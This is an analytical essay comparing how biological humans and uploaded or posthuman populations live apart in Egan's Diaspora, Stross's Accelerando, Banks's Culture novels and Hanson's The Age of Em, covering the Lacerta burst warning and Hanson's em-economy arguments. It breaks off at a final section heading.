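# Separate human and posthuman societies in the work of Egan, Stross, Banks and Hanson

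## What are the four works, and which populations do they describe?

Since the 1980s, a few writers have described in some detail how biological humans might live beside digital or heavily altered successors, sometimes under one government but more often under separate ones. Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997) divides a future Solar System among three peoples. Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005) follows one family through a century in which minds of human origin surpass humanity. Iain M. Banks's Culture stories (1987–2012) put people and far cleverer machines in the same society. Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) is the only non-fiction among them. Hanson is an economist and offers his scenario as a forecast.

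### Uploads, posthumans and polities

An upload would be a copy of a mind, taken from a biological brain and run on a computer. No one has done this with a human brain. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's book, lists the three technologies he thinks it would take: fast, cheap computers; fast, cheap brain scanners; and detailed models of brain cells. The scanner would record how a particular person's brain cells connect, and the models would specify how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. The computer would then use both to simulate the brain's activity over time. If the scan and the models were good enough, the simulation would respond to the world much as the original brain did, and would remember, talk and work like that person.

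A mind in this form can be paused, backed up, duplicated or run faster, unlike a brain. What happens to the original depends on the method. In *Diaspora*, microscopic machines take the body apart while they record the brain, so uploading moves a person from one population to the other. In *Accelerando*, Amber Macx sends an uploaded copy of herself to a nearby star while her biological self stays at home, has a son and dies. The copy returns to find that she has a child she did not give birth to. Copying can thus add a member to one population without taking one from the other. For the politics between neighbouring populations, this may matter more than whether the copy is the same person, which philosophers have long debated.

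A posthuman is a being that descends from humans, or that humans built, and whose mind or body differs greatly from a present-day human's. The term includes uploads, but many posthumans never had a biological brain. In *Orphanogenesis*, the opening chapter of *Diaspora*, Egan (1997) describes a piece of non-sentient software growing a new digital citizen from a "mind seed", a string of instruction codes that works like a genome. The community's founders had translated the earliest seeds from human DNA nine centuries before. Genetic engineering can also change people greatly, so the division between human and posthuman need not match the division between biological and software beings.

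A polity is a population with its own government or its own settled way of making collective decisions. The definition does not require a state because that would exclude the Culture, Banks's invented civilisation. His 1994 essay *A few notes on The Culture* describes it as having no laws, only manners and referenda. A polity also does not need its own territory. Two polities can share a planet, and one can be scattered thinly over a galaxy.

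### The four works

Orion's Millennium imprint published Egan's *Diaspora* in London in 1997, and HarperPrism published it in New York a year later. It is hard science fiction, which takes its physics seriously, though Egan invents much of the physics. The story opens on 15 May 2975 in Konishi polis, a computer two hundred metres beneath the Siberian tundra, with backups all over the Solar System. A polis is a computer-based community with its own charter, and the polises together form a Coalition. Their citizens, some of them uploads and some born as software, make up most of humanity by this date. A much smaller population, the gleisners, are digital minds in robot bodies who live at the pace of biological people and keep mostly to the asteroid belt. Fleshers, the novel's word for biological humans, genetically modified or not, live on the Earth's surface. Twenty-one years into the story,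 a gamma-ray burst strikes the planet, and most of the book follows an expedition to explain it.

*Accelerando* (Stross 2005) began as nine linked stories in *Asimov's*, an American science fiction magazine, running from "Lobsters" in June 2001 to "Survivor" in December 2004. Ace Books published them as a novel on 5 July 2005. The book has three parts, "Slow Takeoff", "Point of Inflexion" and "Singularity", a common name for the point at which technical change outruns anyone's ability to follow it. Each part follows one generation of the Macx family: Manfred, his daughter Amber and her son Sirhan. The story starts in Amsterdam early in this century, where the first uploads to ask Manfred for help are spiny lobsters. By the third part, humans live in cities that float in Saturn's upper atmosphere. Some are biological and some uploaded, and they can switch between the two. Posthuman minds,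 whom the humans call the Vile Offspring, hold the inner Solar System. The lobsters are still around, as are several kinds of alien software, most of it predatory. The final chapter, "Survivor", moves to habitats between the stars, including a spinning diamond cylinder fifty kilometres long.

The Culture series consists of nine novels, a novella and two short stories, which Banks published between 1987 and 2012. Its humans are not from Earth. In Banks's account, the Culture formed about nine thousand years ago from "seven or eight humanoid species". He dates the stories he had written by 1994 to between roughly 1300 and 2100 AD, and later books run past 2700. Earth appears in the novella *The State of the Art*, set in 1977, as a backward planet that a Culture ship is surveying. The Culture's thirty trillion people include humans, drones and Minds. Drones are individual machines of about human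 intelligence. A Mind is a vastly superhuman artificial intelligence that runs a ship or a habitat. Only a fraction of a percent of the population lives on planets. Most live on Orbitals, artificial rings about three million kilometres across, and the rest live on ships or inside hollowed-out asteroids. Machines and humans live in the same places and vote in the same ballots, so the Culture is a single polity. It shares the galaxy with a few dozen major space-faring civilisations and hundreds of minor ones, and a section of the Culture called Contact studies them and sometimes intervenes in their affairs.

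Hanson, who teaches economics at George Mason University, published *The Age of Em* with Oxford University Press in 2016. He told the podcast Future Thinkers, in *FTP030*, that the book resembles a science fiction novel without a plot or characters, and that he had tried to be serious and careful about the setting. He makes one large assumption, that people learn to emulate whole brains before they learn to build human-level artificial intelligence in some other way, and then applies standard results from the sciences and social sciences to the world that follows. Em is his word for an upload that works in a competitive economy. He places the change "sometime in the next century or so" and treats it as the successor to foraging, farming and industry. The book's two populations are ems, who crowd into a few dense, hot cities and work most of the time for wages near subsistence, and biological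 humans, who live comfortably on the margins.

In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson says that most ems are copies of the best few hundred humans, and that most of those copies last only a few hours before they end or retire. He says the ems leave the rest of the Earth to humans, "at least for a while".

The four worlds differ in how their populations are divided. *Diaspora* and Hanson's scenario come closest to the simple case, in which old and new kinds of people already live in different places when the account begins, and biological humans are a minority in both. In *Accelerando* there are no posthumans at the start, and the reader watches the split happen. The Culture is relevant both as a society in which biological people and machines live together and as a strong civilisation among weaker ones. "Posthuman" fits it only loosely, because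 nobody in the Culture descends from anyone on Earth, and machines have designed its machines for nearly all of its history. Still, the relation between its ordinary people and its much more powerful minds is similar enough to the one in the other books to make a comparison worthwhile.

### Borders, contact and speed

Three difficulties recur in these worlds. One is the border problem of who holds which ground and who may cross. Ground here means more than land, since a digital population may care less about land than about sunlight, raw matter and room for its computers. Unlike a traveller between two present-day countries, a flesher who joins a polis has to give up having a body. Visiting is therefore very different from joining. Early in *Diaspora*, two polis citizens, Yatima and Inoshiro, visit a flesher community near the ruins of Atlanta by borrowing abandoned gleisner bodies, and they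 remain citizens throughout. A flesher has no equally easy way to visit a polis. Nearly all permanent migration across such a border can go one way, even if the border is formally open in both directions.

The contact problem is how unequal parties communicate, trust each other and intervene in each other's affairs. Banks's Contact, with a capital "C", is an organisation that deals with this problem. A scene in *Orphanogenesis* illustrates it. Gleisners are using a laser to nudge an asteroid that might otherwise hit the Earth in three hundred thousand years, and polis citizens gather to watch. One of them remarks that if the laser slips, the fleshers will die in pain, whereas Konishi has backups elsewhere. No flesher takes part in the scene. The operation is for the fleshers' benefit and they carry almost all of the risk, but to check it they would have to redo a calculation that the gleisners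 themselves had only recently become able to do. Even a stronger party that means well can leave the weaker one with little choice but to trust it.

The speed problem is what follows when one side thinks far faster than the other. A convenient measure is the speed ratio:

speed ratio = subjective time that a digital mind experiences ÷ time that a biological human experiences over the same interval

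In *Diaspora*, citizens can think about 800 times faster than fleshers. Their unit of time, the tau, is one subjective second, or a little over a thousandth of a second to a flesher. The newborn Yatima has a vocabulary of ten thousand words by just under half a million tau, or about ten minutes on a flesher's clock. A live view of lions on the savanna looks frozen to Yatima, who soon loses interest. Hanson's typical em runs at about 1,000 times human speed, so it experiences more than two and a half years in one human day.

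The four works combine two separate advantages, speed and intelligence, in different proportions. Ems are copies of able but ordinary human minds, so a typical em differs from a capable human mainly in speed. The Vile Offspring and the Minds are both faster than humans and beyond human understanding. Polis citizens can slow themselves down to talk to a flesher, and gleisners choose to live at flesher speed because they think it important, but no similar adjustment would let a human keep up with a Mind.

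| Work | Kind and date | When and where | Populations | Who lives where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Diaspora* | Novel, 1997 | Solar System from 2975, later far beyond it | Polis citizens, gleisners, fleshers | Citizens in protected computers; gleisners in space, mostly the asteroid belt; fleshers on Earth |
| *Accelerando* | Novel, 2005, from stories of 2001–2004 | Early 21st century to some centuries later; Earth, Saturn, other stars | Biological humans and human uploads, Vile Offspring, uploaded lobsters, alien software | In the third part, Vile Offspring in the inner Solar System; humans at Saturn and later between the stars |
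| The Culture series | Novels and stories, 1987–2012; essay, 1994 | Milky Way, from about 1300 AD to after 2700 | Humans not of Earth, drones, Minds; many other civilisations | Humans and machines together on Orbitals, ships and asteroids; other civilisations in their own regions |
| *The Age of Em* | Non-fiction forecast, 2016 | Earth, within the next century or so | Ems, biological humans | Ems in a few dense cities; humans across the rest of the Earth |

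## How do the peoples of Egan's Diaspora live apart, and why does the division end?

When *Diaspora* opens in 2975, its three peoples have lived apart for nearly nine centuries. The polises date their calendar from 1 January 2065, and the mass uploading that filled them came later that century. Egan hints at old quarrels between the peoples, but nobody fights over land in the early chapters. Much of what kept the peace also helps explain why so many people die when it ends.

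### Who holds which ground

The fleshers live in scattered enclaves on the Earth's surface. Kirkus Reviews described them as a tiny minority of humanity, about as rare as the gleisners. A few gleisners live outside the asteroid belt, including the astronomer Karpal, who is on the Moon. The citizens are numerous but take up almost no room. One of the polis copies that later leave for the stars is about ten centimetres long. Konishi's hardware is under Siberia, so its citizens share the planet with the fleshers.

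Egan implies that the gleisners agreed long ago to leave the Earth to the fleshers in order to avoid conflict. For the citizens, the best lead is a reader's recollection. Rynn (2018), in *Diaspora by Greg Egan*, started a discussion on the forum of Orion's Arm, a collaborative science fiction setting that took some early inspiration from the novel. Another member, Drashner1, recalled passing mentions that the polises and the fleshers had cut their communication networks off from each other after "abuses on both sides", and that the polises kept the location of their hardware secret as a precaution. A recollection twenty years after publication is weak evidence for the details, but it fits the plot, in which two citizens who are curious about Atlanta have to go there in borrowed robot bodies instead of calling.

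Although bodies cannot cross the border, citizens can look in on the fleshers' forests through cameras at any time. In the first chapter, Egan mentions drones that wander the Earth's forests and oceans and probes that orbit every planet and moon, all of which send data to any citizen who asks for it. The fleshers seem to have no comparable view of the polises.

The citizens stay away mostly because they want nothing on the surface. They can design any landscape inside a polis with a small fraction of the resources a real one would take. A post in The New Atlantis notes that citizens can take on a robot body whenever they wish but seldom do, and that some dismiss embodied minds as "bacteria with spaceships". In the novel, this taste for restraint leaves the fleshers alone for a very long time, though whether it could hold back a digital population for good is uncertain.

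The separation between fleshers and citizens takes almost no effort to maintain, because hardly anyone wants to cross the border and so nobody has to patrol it. But it also gives the two groups no regular reason to talk to each other, and they seem to have no embassy or joint council where they could do so.

### How a charter works

A polis's charter sets out its aims, its philosophy, and its attitude to other polises and the physical world. Citizens have to respect the charter of the polis they live in, but anyone who comes to disagree with it can move to another, which is easy for software. Dissenters therefore have little need to persuade their fellow citizens, and the Coalition can hold communities whose members agree about very little.

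The two polises most important to the story, Konishi and Carter-Zimmerman, disagree about whether the physical world deserves attention. Konishi's citizens spend their time on abstract mathematics and philosophy. According to *A Book*, Call to Reason's review of the novel, they think the real universe deserves no more study than an arbitrary virtual one. They are so wary of bodies that they think even simulated touch infringes a person's autonomy. In Carter-Zimmerman, tangible bodies are the norm, and citizens consider the physical universe the only one worth serious study. They treat virtual worlds as aids to understanding it or as a pastime.

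Another review, Yee's *Diaspora* (2000), describes the same split among the polises in general. Some have introverted charters, while others have charters for people who want to stay in touch with the physical world. Ashton-Laval, a polis for artists, is introverted like Konishi. In Lokhande, citizens think so slowly that they can watch mountains wear away.

Konishi's founders also designed the polis to protect each citizen against all the others. The software that grows new minds can end the process at any sign of damage until the mind meets the polis's definition of self-awareness. When Yatima, the newborn citizen at the centre of the story, meets that definition, the software issues Yatima with two enormous numbers, one public and one private, and gives up all control over the program in which Yatima's mind runs. Another citizen can then check Yatima's identity by sending a random number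 scrambled with the public number, which only the holder of the private number can unscramble. No other software in the polis can alter Yatima without permission, so no court or police force has to enforce this protection.

This protection can be cruel. A citizen who goes mad may be too confused to authorise help or choose to die, and because nobody else can step in, they could suffer for trillions of subjective seconds (a trillion seconds is about 32,000 years). Konishi's citizens accept this as a consequence of their autonomy, which gives each of them "an inalienable right to madness and suffering". Living by this rule leaves them poorly prepared for outsiders who refuse to be rescued.

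### The fleshers' own divisions

Some fleshers may have more in common with a citizen than with each other. The statics have kept the natural human genome. The exuberants have changed theirs, some modestly, for better health or a longer life, and others enough to live in the sea. The dream apes are among the most altered. Their ancestors bred out speech and some higher brain functions because they wanted to be innocent and close to nature. Publishers Weekly's review of the American edition of *Diaspora* noted that engineered mutations had caused communication problems throughout the species. Fleshers' minds vary so much that they cannot have any worldwide civilisation, let alone a government that could speak for all of them.

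Reviewers tend to judge the statics harshly. Call to Reason describes them as the most dangerous of the fleshers, subject to every natural paranoia and phobia. On the forum, a member called stevebowers saw them as close to Luddites. Rynn objected that the fleshers the reader actually meets are nothing like Luddites. They speak casually of being biologically immortal, and they live near the ruins of Atlanta in a rainforest where the daytime temperature reaches 45°C and the plants move aside for anyone who gives off the right scent.

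The Bridgers try to hold flesher society together. They alter their own minds so that their colony includes a range of intermediates between one kind of flesher and another. A static can understand a slightly altered neighbour, who can understand a more altered one, and so on, until a message reaches an exuberant whom the static could never have talked to directly. As Rynn remembers the book, nobody is more than four people away from the most different mind in the chain.

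Each interpreter in a chain can introduce mistakes, and the people at the two ends have to trust interpreters they cannot check. The chain also connects only different kinds of flesher, and nobody seems to have extended it to the gleisners or the citizens.

### Crossing by Introdus

The Introdus, a word coined as the opposite of "exodus", is the migration of fleshers into the polises. The word also names the tool that carries it out. Virus-sized machines take the body apart while chemically turning the brain into a crystalline computer. A permanent return to the flesh would therefore require a newly made body, and anyone returning would have to give up their backups and the freedom to redesign their own mind, so few people would have much reason to do it. The polises also attract gleisners. Karpal eventually gives up his robot body and joins Carter-Zimmerman because he thinks that a mind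 programmed around a body cannot understand physics deeply enough.

After centuries of one-way migration into the polises, the remaining fleshers are no longer typical of the original population. Those who were tempted to upload did so, and their descendants are citizens. As stevebowers pointed out in a reply to Rynn, the fleshers' opposition to uploading is unsurprising, since they descend from the humans who did not upload. They are therefore the people least inclined to upload in an emergency, even though they most need that escape route.

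The fleshers may also have bad memories of the first migration. Rynn, who admits that the details are unclear, thinks the years around 2100 brought climate damage, overpopulation and finally economic collapse, and that the departure of so many people for virtual worlds helped cause the collapse. The Bridgers came to Atlanta from the Mediterranean and found the region empty after a plague. On this reading, the Earth's surface has been recovering slowly for centuries, without help from the citizens or the gleisners. If so, a flesher could easily have grown up believing that the Introdus was something the polises had once done to the world.

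### The Lacerta burst

Yatima's first trip to Atlanta, in a borrowed gleisner body, is Inoshiro's idea. Orlando Venetti, one of the leaders of the Bridgers' colony there, and his partner Liana Zabini welcome the two visitors. Fleshers don't give off the identifying signal that every person in a polis does, so Yatima has to make a conscious effort to remember that they are real people. Twenty-one years later, this acquaintance is the closest thing the citizens and Atlanta have to a diplomatic channel.

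In 2996 Karpal is tracking Lac G-1, a pair of neutron stars in the constellation Lacerta, with a gravitational-wave detector on the Moon. Neutron stars are the tiny, extremely dense remains of exploded stars. Two that orbit each other lose energy as gravitational waves, so they slowly spiral inwards until they collide. Physicists had expected this pair to last another seven million years. Karpal works out from irregularities in the orbit that a flash of gamma rays from the collision will reach the Earth within four days.

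Gravitational waves and gamma rays both travel at the speed of light, so no sign of the collision itself could arrive before the burst. Karpal has to rely on the last few days of the orbit, so the citizens can offer the fleshers only a prediction, and one that contradicts the accepted physics.

Yatima and Inoshiro return to Atlanta, where the fleshers have gathered for a conference, and urge them to move into the polises or at least take shelter. Many reject the advice, and others do not grasp its urgency in time. A static diplomat stirs up the meeting by accusing the visitors of coming to trick or force the fleshers into a new Introdus, and many of the fleshers believe the accusation.

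The burst arrives shortly afterwards, wrecking the atmosphere and causing a mass extinction. Gamma rays from a real nearby burst would break up nitrogen and oxygen molecules high in the atmosphere, and the fragments would form compounds that destroy much of the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. In Egan's novel, the sunlight itself becomes deadly. Call to Reason describes a scene in which Yatima sits on a swing with a flesher child and the sun comes out from behind clouds. The sight brings an instinctive but mistaken feeling of hope.

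The gleisners and the polises survive because their builders had hardened them against cosmic radiation. Liana dies. Over the next few years, Yatima and other citizens work with gleisners to find the fleshers who are still alive, as their air and food fail, and offer to upload them.

### Why nobody believes the warning

The messengers are two private citizens with no official standing, in second-hand robot bodies, and they address a meeting of people who already have trouble understanding one another. The two sides have been on separate networks for so long that no office exists to vouch for the messengers, and few people on either side have met anyone from the other. This didn't matter when the gleisners moved an asteroid out of the Earth's way in the opening chapter, because they needed nothing from the fleshers. This time the fleshers have to act for themselves, and the citizens' 800-fold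 speed doesn't help because the fleshers have to listen, argue and decide at their own pace.

The fleshers also have no way to check the claim. The evidence comes from a gleisner's instrument on the Moon, and to judge it themselves they would need a detector and someone who could read it. A rough calculation shows how weak the messengers' position is. Seven million years is about 2.6 billion days, so if the collision were equally likely at any time in that period, the chance of it falling in a particular four-day window would be about one in 640 million. If a flesher thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that citizens would invent a disaster to bring in the last people outside, then on these figures a hoax is about 640 times likelier than a burst.

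The first figure is too harsh because the theory behind it might be wrong, and in fact it is. A flesher who allowed even a one-in-ten-thousand chance that the physicists had made exactly this mistake should have believed the visitors, or at least gone underground. But a flesher who remembered the old abuses would probably put the chance of a trick above one in a million. Each flesher's conclusion depends almost entirely on how much they already trust the physicists and the polises, and the conference offers no way to narrow those differences in trust in four days.

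The proposed remedy also gives the fleshers grounds for suspicion. The visitors are asking them to abandon their land and their bodies and join the visitors' own population. A polity that wanted to annex the fleshers would ask for the same thing, and would probably give a similar reason. The diplomat's theory is false, and the citizens have nothing to gain, since they already outnumber the fleshers and have no use for the surface, but the fleshers have to take that on trust as well. Advice to take shelter is not suspicious in the same way, and the fleshers might have been more receptive to it if it had come alone and from somebody else. Coming from the same two visitors, it could easily look like the first step towards the polis.

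It is hard to see what Yatima and Inoshiro could have said to overcome all this. Useful steps would have had to come decades earlier, such as giving a few fleshers access to the lunar data or agreeing on a drill for threats from space that did not end in uploading. The Bridgers had the right technique and could have tried it on the gleisners, who at least live at flesher speed. The technique can reach much further. Later in the book Orlando, by then a citizen, makes a series of copies of himself, each with a slightly different mind from the one before, until the last copy can communicate with an alien intelligence.

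### Rescue without consent

After the burst, nobody can dispute the evidence, but the rescuers must still decide what to do about people who refuse to be uploaded or can no longer answer. Most of them offer to upload fleshers but don't force them, following the principle that Konishi applies to its own citizens. Konishi forbids repairing even a mad citizen without permission, so it would be odd to give a sane flesher less protection.

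Orlando is the exception. Reboil's *Diaspora (novel)*, a short wiki entry, records that he is mortally wounded in the storm after the burst and that Yatima scans him with the Introdus, which kills his body. Yatima does this by force, refusing to let him die. This is the book's clearest case of what the diplomat had warned about, and Yatima was one of the two who had come to say that the fear was groundless.

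There are good reasons for Yatima's decision to upload the dying Orlando without his consent. Any sane citizen of a polis is free to choose extinction, so uploading a flesher lets him choose between life and death, a choice he would lose by dying. Orlando also goes on to live a full life, joining the expedition to the stars and creating a son, Paolo. But his later life cannot supply the missing consent, since any approval would come from a mind that the upload produced. Someone who doubts that an upload is the same person as the original would say that Yatima killed a dying man and made somebody else. One copy of Orlando later commits suicide, which the reader learns only second-hand and without an explanation of his reasons.

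Uploading everyone by force before the burst would have been much harder to defend. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that if a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, others may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. Many of the fleshers at the conference resemble him in one way, since they refuse because of a false belief. But the citizens do have time to warn them, and Mill thought that where the danger is not certain, others should only warn the man and leave the risk to him. A forced Introdus would also deprive the fleshers of their bodies and homes, while the man pulled off the bridge keeps his. If Karpal had been mistaken, the citizens would have dismantled an entire people because of one astronomer's reading of an orbit that nobody understood.

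Any rule based on consent is hard to apply to the child on the swing and to the dream apes. Parents normally decide for a small child, but courts in many countries will overrule parents who refuse a blood transfusion that would save the child's life. By that reasoning, uploading a child who is certain to die seems easier to justify than uploading an adult who has refused. The dream apes could not have understood the warning, let alone answered it, because their ancestors had chosen that condition for them. Someone else would have had to decide on their behalf, and since every other flesher was in the same danger, it might well have been a citizen.

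Konishi's rule still holds after the disaster. Inoshiro cannot bear the deaths and installs an "outlook", a set of beliefs that reinforce themselves once a citizen has adopted them. Inoshiro then stops caring about the physical world. Yatima discovers this and argues for a move to Carter-Zimmerman, but the outlook has removed any wish to go. Under the rule, Yatima cannot undo the change because Inoshiro made it to their own mind, although Yatima was able to override a dying flesher's wishes about his body.

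### What is left

No flesher community appears to survive. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Egan, Greg* says that the disaster destroys the minority who preferred to remain in the flesh on Earth. LoPilato, in *In Praise of the Info Dump*, writes of the fleshers' extinction. Call to Reason says that they are "effectively" wiped out. The qualifier is justified because some people hold out on the surface for a while, and those who accept the rescuers' offer live on as citizens.

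The old division of territory contributed to this by giving the fleshers the whole of one planet but nowhere else. Konishi could have lost its Siberian hardware and carried on from copies elsewhere in the Solar System, and the gleisners were spread over many bodies in space. The fleshers could not make backups of themselves as individuals, but a well-shielded colony elsewhere could have preserved their population. Nine centuries of peace on the surface gave them little reason to start one.

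According to LoPilato, many of Konishi's citizens respond to the burst by reprogramming themselves to care only for pleasure and solipsistic pursuits. Yatima leaves for Carter-Zimmerman, which sends a thousand copies of itself towards the stars to find out why the physicists were wrong. Easy movement between polises probably deepens the split, because citizens whom the burst persuades to take the physical world seriously can leave an introverted polis, and those who stay have fewer people to contradict them. Call to Reason reports that the polises outside the expedition become more inward-looking and almost forget that the real universe exists, while Carter-Zimmerman's citizens try to draw them out.

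Peaceful separation works in *Diaspora* as long as nothing outside disturbs it. The polises never attack, the gleisners never come back for the land, and the fleshers die of an astronomical event. In the Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview with Karen Burnham* (2021), Burnham, who wrote a book on Egan, says that his posthumans often end up in a conflict of "man vs. nature" that they have to resolve by understanding it. She also quotes him as saying that most literature ignores or trivialises the fact that we live in a physical universe whose laws we can discover. A writer who thinks this would naturally choose a disaster from the sky and prefer Carter-Zimmerman to Konishi. Egan is less interested in whether the separation would have survived ambition, greed or a quarrel over resources, and the novel hardly tests this.

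The gamma-ray burst Egan chose as the shock is reasonably plausible. In 2017, twenty years after the novel came out, astronomers observed two neutron stars merge in another galaxy and detected the resulting gamma-ray burst. Only Egan's invented physics makes Lac G-1's neutron stars collide seven million years early. The expedition then learns of a greater but less plausible danger, which can be escaped only by leaving the visible universe. *Against the Empire* (2008), a paper on how advanced civilisations might develop, calls the novel's galaxy-wide catastrophe "astrophysically untenable" and treats it as mainly a dramatic device. Within the story, the catastrophe means that even the polises' backups across the Solar System would not have saved them forever.

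A great many people die because the warning fails, but that failure may not be what ends flesher society. Shelter would have protected people from the flash but left them with a ruined atmosphere and very little to eat. Uploading would have saved them, but as citizens rather than fleshers. If everyone at the conference had believed Yatima and acted at once, far fewer people would have died, but there would still have been no fleshers on Earth a few years later.

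## Why would biological humans survive beside Hanson's em cities?

The fleshers of *Diaspora* own nothing in the polises, and no citizen depends on them. In Robin Hanson's non-fiction scenario, biological humans lose their jobs to ems but start out owning the land, computers and companies that the ems work with. The humans' survival depends mostly on whether the ems keep honouring that ownership.

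Hanson already held the core of this view in *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994), which argued that fast, cheap copying would push wages down while total wealth rose, and that everyone would do better to accept uploads, or at worst tax them, than to delay or segregate them. His later book adds a growth rate, a description of the cities and an argument about property.

### How copying makes labour cheap

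Today, a firm that wants another good lawyer has to find someone who has spent decades growing up and training. Hanson told Gizmodo that with ems, a firm could train one good lawyer and then make a billion copies.

Suppose an em lawyer earns ten times what it costs to run one. Another copy would be very profitable, so somebody makes one and charges a little less for its work. This continues until the wage barely covers hardware rent, power and cooling. If all the lawyers were copies of one person, they might agree to hold out for more, but copies of other people would undercut them. Hanson estimates on his website for *The Age of Em* that about a thousand scanned humans and a thousand useful adjustments to their minds would provide enough competition to keep almost all wages within a factor of four of running costs.

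Ems can put humans out of work just by being cheaper, even if they are no cleverer. A wage that covers an em's computer time will not pay for a human's food and housing. Hanson told MIT IDE that all humans must retire, and quickly.

Each em earns very little, but there are so many that Hanson expects total wages to make up a larger fraction of world income than they do now. Owners of capital, including the retired humans, would share a smaller fraction of a much larger total.

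### How fast the economy grows

A factory can make a machine in days, but raising an adult worker takes about two decades. Hanson told The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, that this delay is a big limit on economic growth today. Ems would remove it because factories could make workers as fast as any other equipment. He guesses that the economy might then double every month instead of every fifteen years.

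Hanson bases the monthly figure on two rough estimates, which his George Mason colleague, the economist Bryan Caplan, quotes in a critical post on Econlib (2016). One starts from special 3D printers that can make about half their own parts in three days. If the other half took equally long, a printer could copy itself in about a week, and if it took ten times as long, in about five weeks. The other estimate is historical. Farming economies grew far faster than foraging ones, and industrial economies far faster than farming ones. One more jump of similar size would give a doubling time between a week and a month. Hanson admits that this is only a weak clue, and uses one month for the rest of the book.

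Hanson estimates the length of the em era from the same history. By his count, each era so far has had larger communities and faster growth than the one before, but a similar total number of people. If that pattern holds, the next era would have communities of about a trillion and last a year or two. An economy that doubled every month would double twelve to twenty-four times in that period, and after the first twelve doublings it would be 4,096 times larger.

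Caplan calls the growth forecast Hanson's "single craziest claim". He expects hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning rules to scarce natural resources, and says that if ems are bad at any crucial task, humans will have to do it at their usual pace. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate. Hanson replied that someone could have used the same argument to rule out the jumps to farming and industry. Obstacles delayed those eras but did not prevent them, and a city or nation that cleared the obstacles to an em economy might quickly dominate the world. Caplan answered in a second post on *The Age of Em* that an economy that doubles every month must overcome bottlenecks that arrive faster and faster.

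The evidence favors Caplan here. Getting a printer to make half of its own parts is far easier than reproducing chip factories, mines and power stations, which would all have to multiply at the same pace. Still, the earlier jumps in growth are a good reason not to treat today's rate as the maximum.

### Why ems crowd into hot cities

Ems gain from living close together, as people do now, but they avoid the traffic that limits the size of a human city. They can meet in virtual reality without moving their hardware, as long as they are near enough for signals to pass without a noticeable delay. Hanson therefore expects most of them to live in a few very large city-states.

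So much computing in one place produces a lot of heat, and Hanson thinks cooling pipes would fill roughly half of a city's volume. The pipes might bring in ice slurry and carry out near-boiling water, in which case the hardware would be that hot too. Buildings would connect into a lattice to resist the wind. Reason reports his speculation that the first em city might appear in Norway, and adds that space in the cities would be too valuable to use for humans and their physical needs. A human resident would need insulation, air and food, and would have to outbid all the ems who could run in the same space.

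Ems would also have little reason to leave their cities. They work and relax in virtual places, and physical transport seems very slow to them, so they make most things locally. Humans keep the countryside because ems have better uses for their money than moving there.

This protection is less secure than the one the fleshers had, because ems stay off the land on account of its price rather than from preference, as the citizens of *Diaspora* do. If the em cities covered 1,000 square kilometres at the start and their area doubled every month along with the economy, they would cover all the land on Earth in a little over seventeen months. Hanson expects cities to become taller and denser, so they should spread more slowly, but the calculation helps explain why he says only that ems would leave the rest of the Earth to humans for a while.

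### What humans live on

Humans could own real estate, shares, bonds and patents, and many would hold them through pension funds. Hanson expects their fraction of the world's wealth to fall while their total wealth rises fast.

Two retired neighbours, Anna and Ben, each spend $2,000 at the start of every month. Anna begins with $5,000 and Ben with $3,000. Whatever they have left is in a fund that tracks the whole economy, so it doubles by the end of the month. If prices stay the same and W₀ is the starting sum, the balance after n months is:

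balance = $4,000 + 2ⁿ × (W₀ − $4,000)

| Months elapsed | Size of economy (start = 1) | Anna's balance | Anna's share of the economy (start = 100%) | Ben's balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $5,000 | 100% | $3,000 |
| 1 | 2 | $6,000 | 60% | $2,000 |
| 2 | 4 | $8,000 | 40% | $0 |
| 6 | 64 | $68,000 | 21% | $0 |
| 12 | 4,096 | $4,100,000 | 20% | $0 |

After a year Anna is 820 times richer, although her share of the economy has fallen by four-fifths. Ben runs out of money after two months. Anyone who starts with less than $4,000, or two months' spending, will eventually run out too. Many people today have less than that in savings, so humans can be rich as a group while many of them have nothing.

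The line also depends heavily on the growth rate. If Caplan is right and ems at most double today's growth, to roughly 10% a year, Anna would need about $250,000 to live on her returns indefinitely. Humans might still lose their wages, since cheap copies would undercut them at any growth rate, but far fewer could live on their savings.

Even Anna's millions may buy less than they seem to. In a comment under Caplan's post, Hanson wrote that an em economy mostly produces what ems need to subsist, such as computers, energy and cooling. Anna could afford vastly more computing, but there would be no more beaches than before. She also needs the right investments, because a fixed pension would not grow with the economy and a house far from any em city might gain little value. Hanson advises people to diversify away from wages before the em era begins.

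Ben would need help from relatives, charity or a government. Paying $2,000 a month to eight billion people would cost about $190 trillion a year, which is more than the world produces now. After the economy had doubled six times, the same payments would take less than 3% of output. The money would soon be easy to raise, but Ben needs it in the third month, and he needs a government that can tax the ems.

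### Why ems might leave human property alone

Hanson's argument starts from how people treat retirees today. Workers could in principle kill all the retirees and take their savings, but they don't, partly because doing so would threaten the legal, financial and political systems everyone relies on. If a court can cancel one group's shares, other owners have to wonder whether theirs are next. Workers also have parents and friends who are retired.

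Hanson thinks the same considerations could restrain ems if they share institutions with humans, or use closely connected ones, and keep many direct social ties to humans. He notes that ems don't expect to become human, whereas workers expect to retire one day. But ems do expect to become retired ems, because after a few subjective centuries their minds grow too inflexible to compete. They then depend on others to respect their property even though they no longer work, so a rule that protects idle owners would protect them too.

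On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson compares the arrival of far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree with no skills to offer mostly wants the locals to be law-abiding enough to respect property. Ideally, the locals would use the same property law among themselves, since they would then have their own reasons to maintain it.

The argument is a good one, but history suggests that shared institutions and social ties are not enough to protect a minority. German Jews in the 1930s shared courts, banks and neighbourhoods with other Germans, and the state still took their property while leaving most other owners' property alone. A government can reassure everyone else by defining its victims clearly, and few definitions would be clearer than "biological". Social ties may also weaken. Hanson expects ems to be grateful to humans but not to respect them, and he lists whether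 an em remembers the human era among the things that would divide ems from each other.

Hanson's argument gets stronger as humans come to own a smaller share of the economy. Ems then have less to gain by robbing them, but the alarm among other owners could do ems just as much harm. On this reasoning, ems would be most tempted to rob humans early on, when humans own nearly everything. That is also when ems depend most on human institutions and have the most human friends.

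### Caplan's sum and Alexander's economy without people

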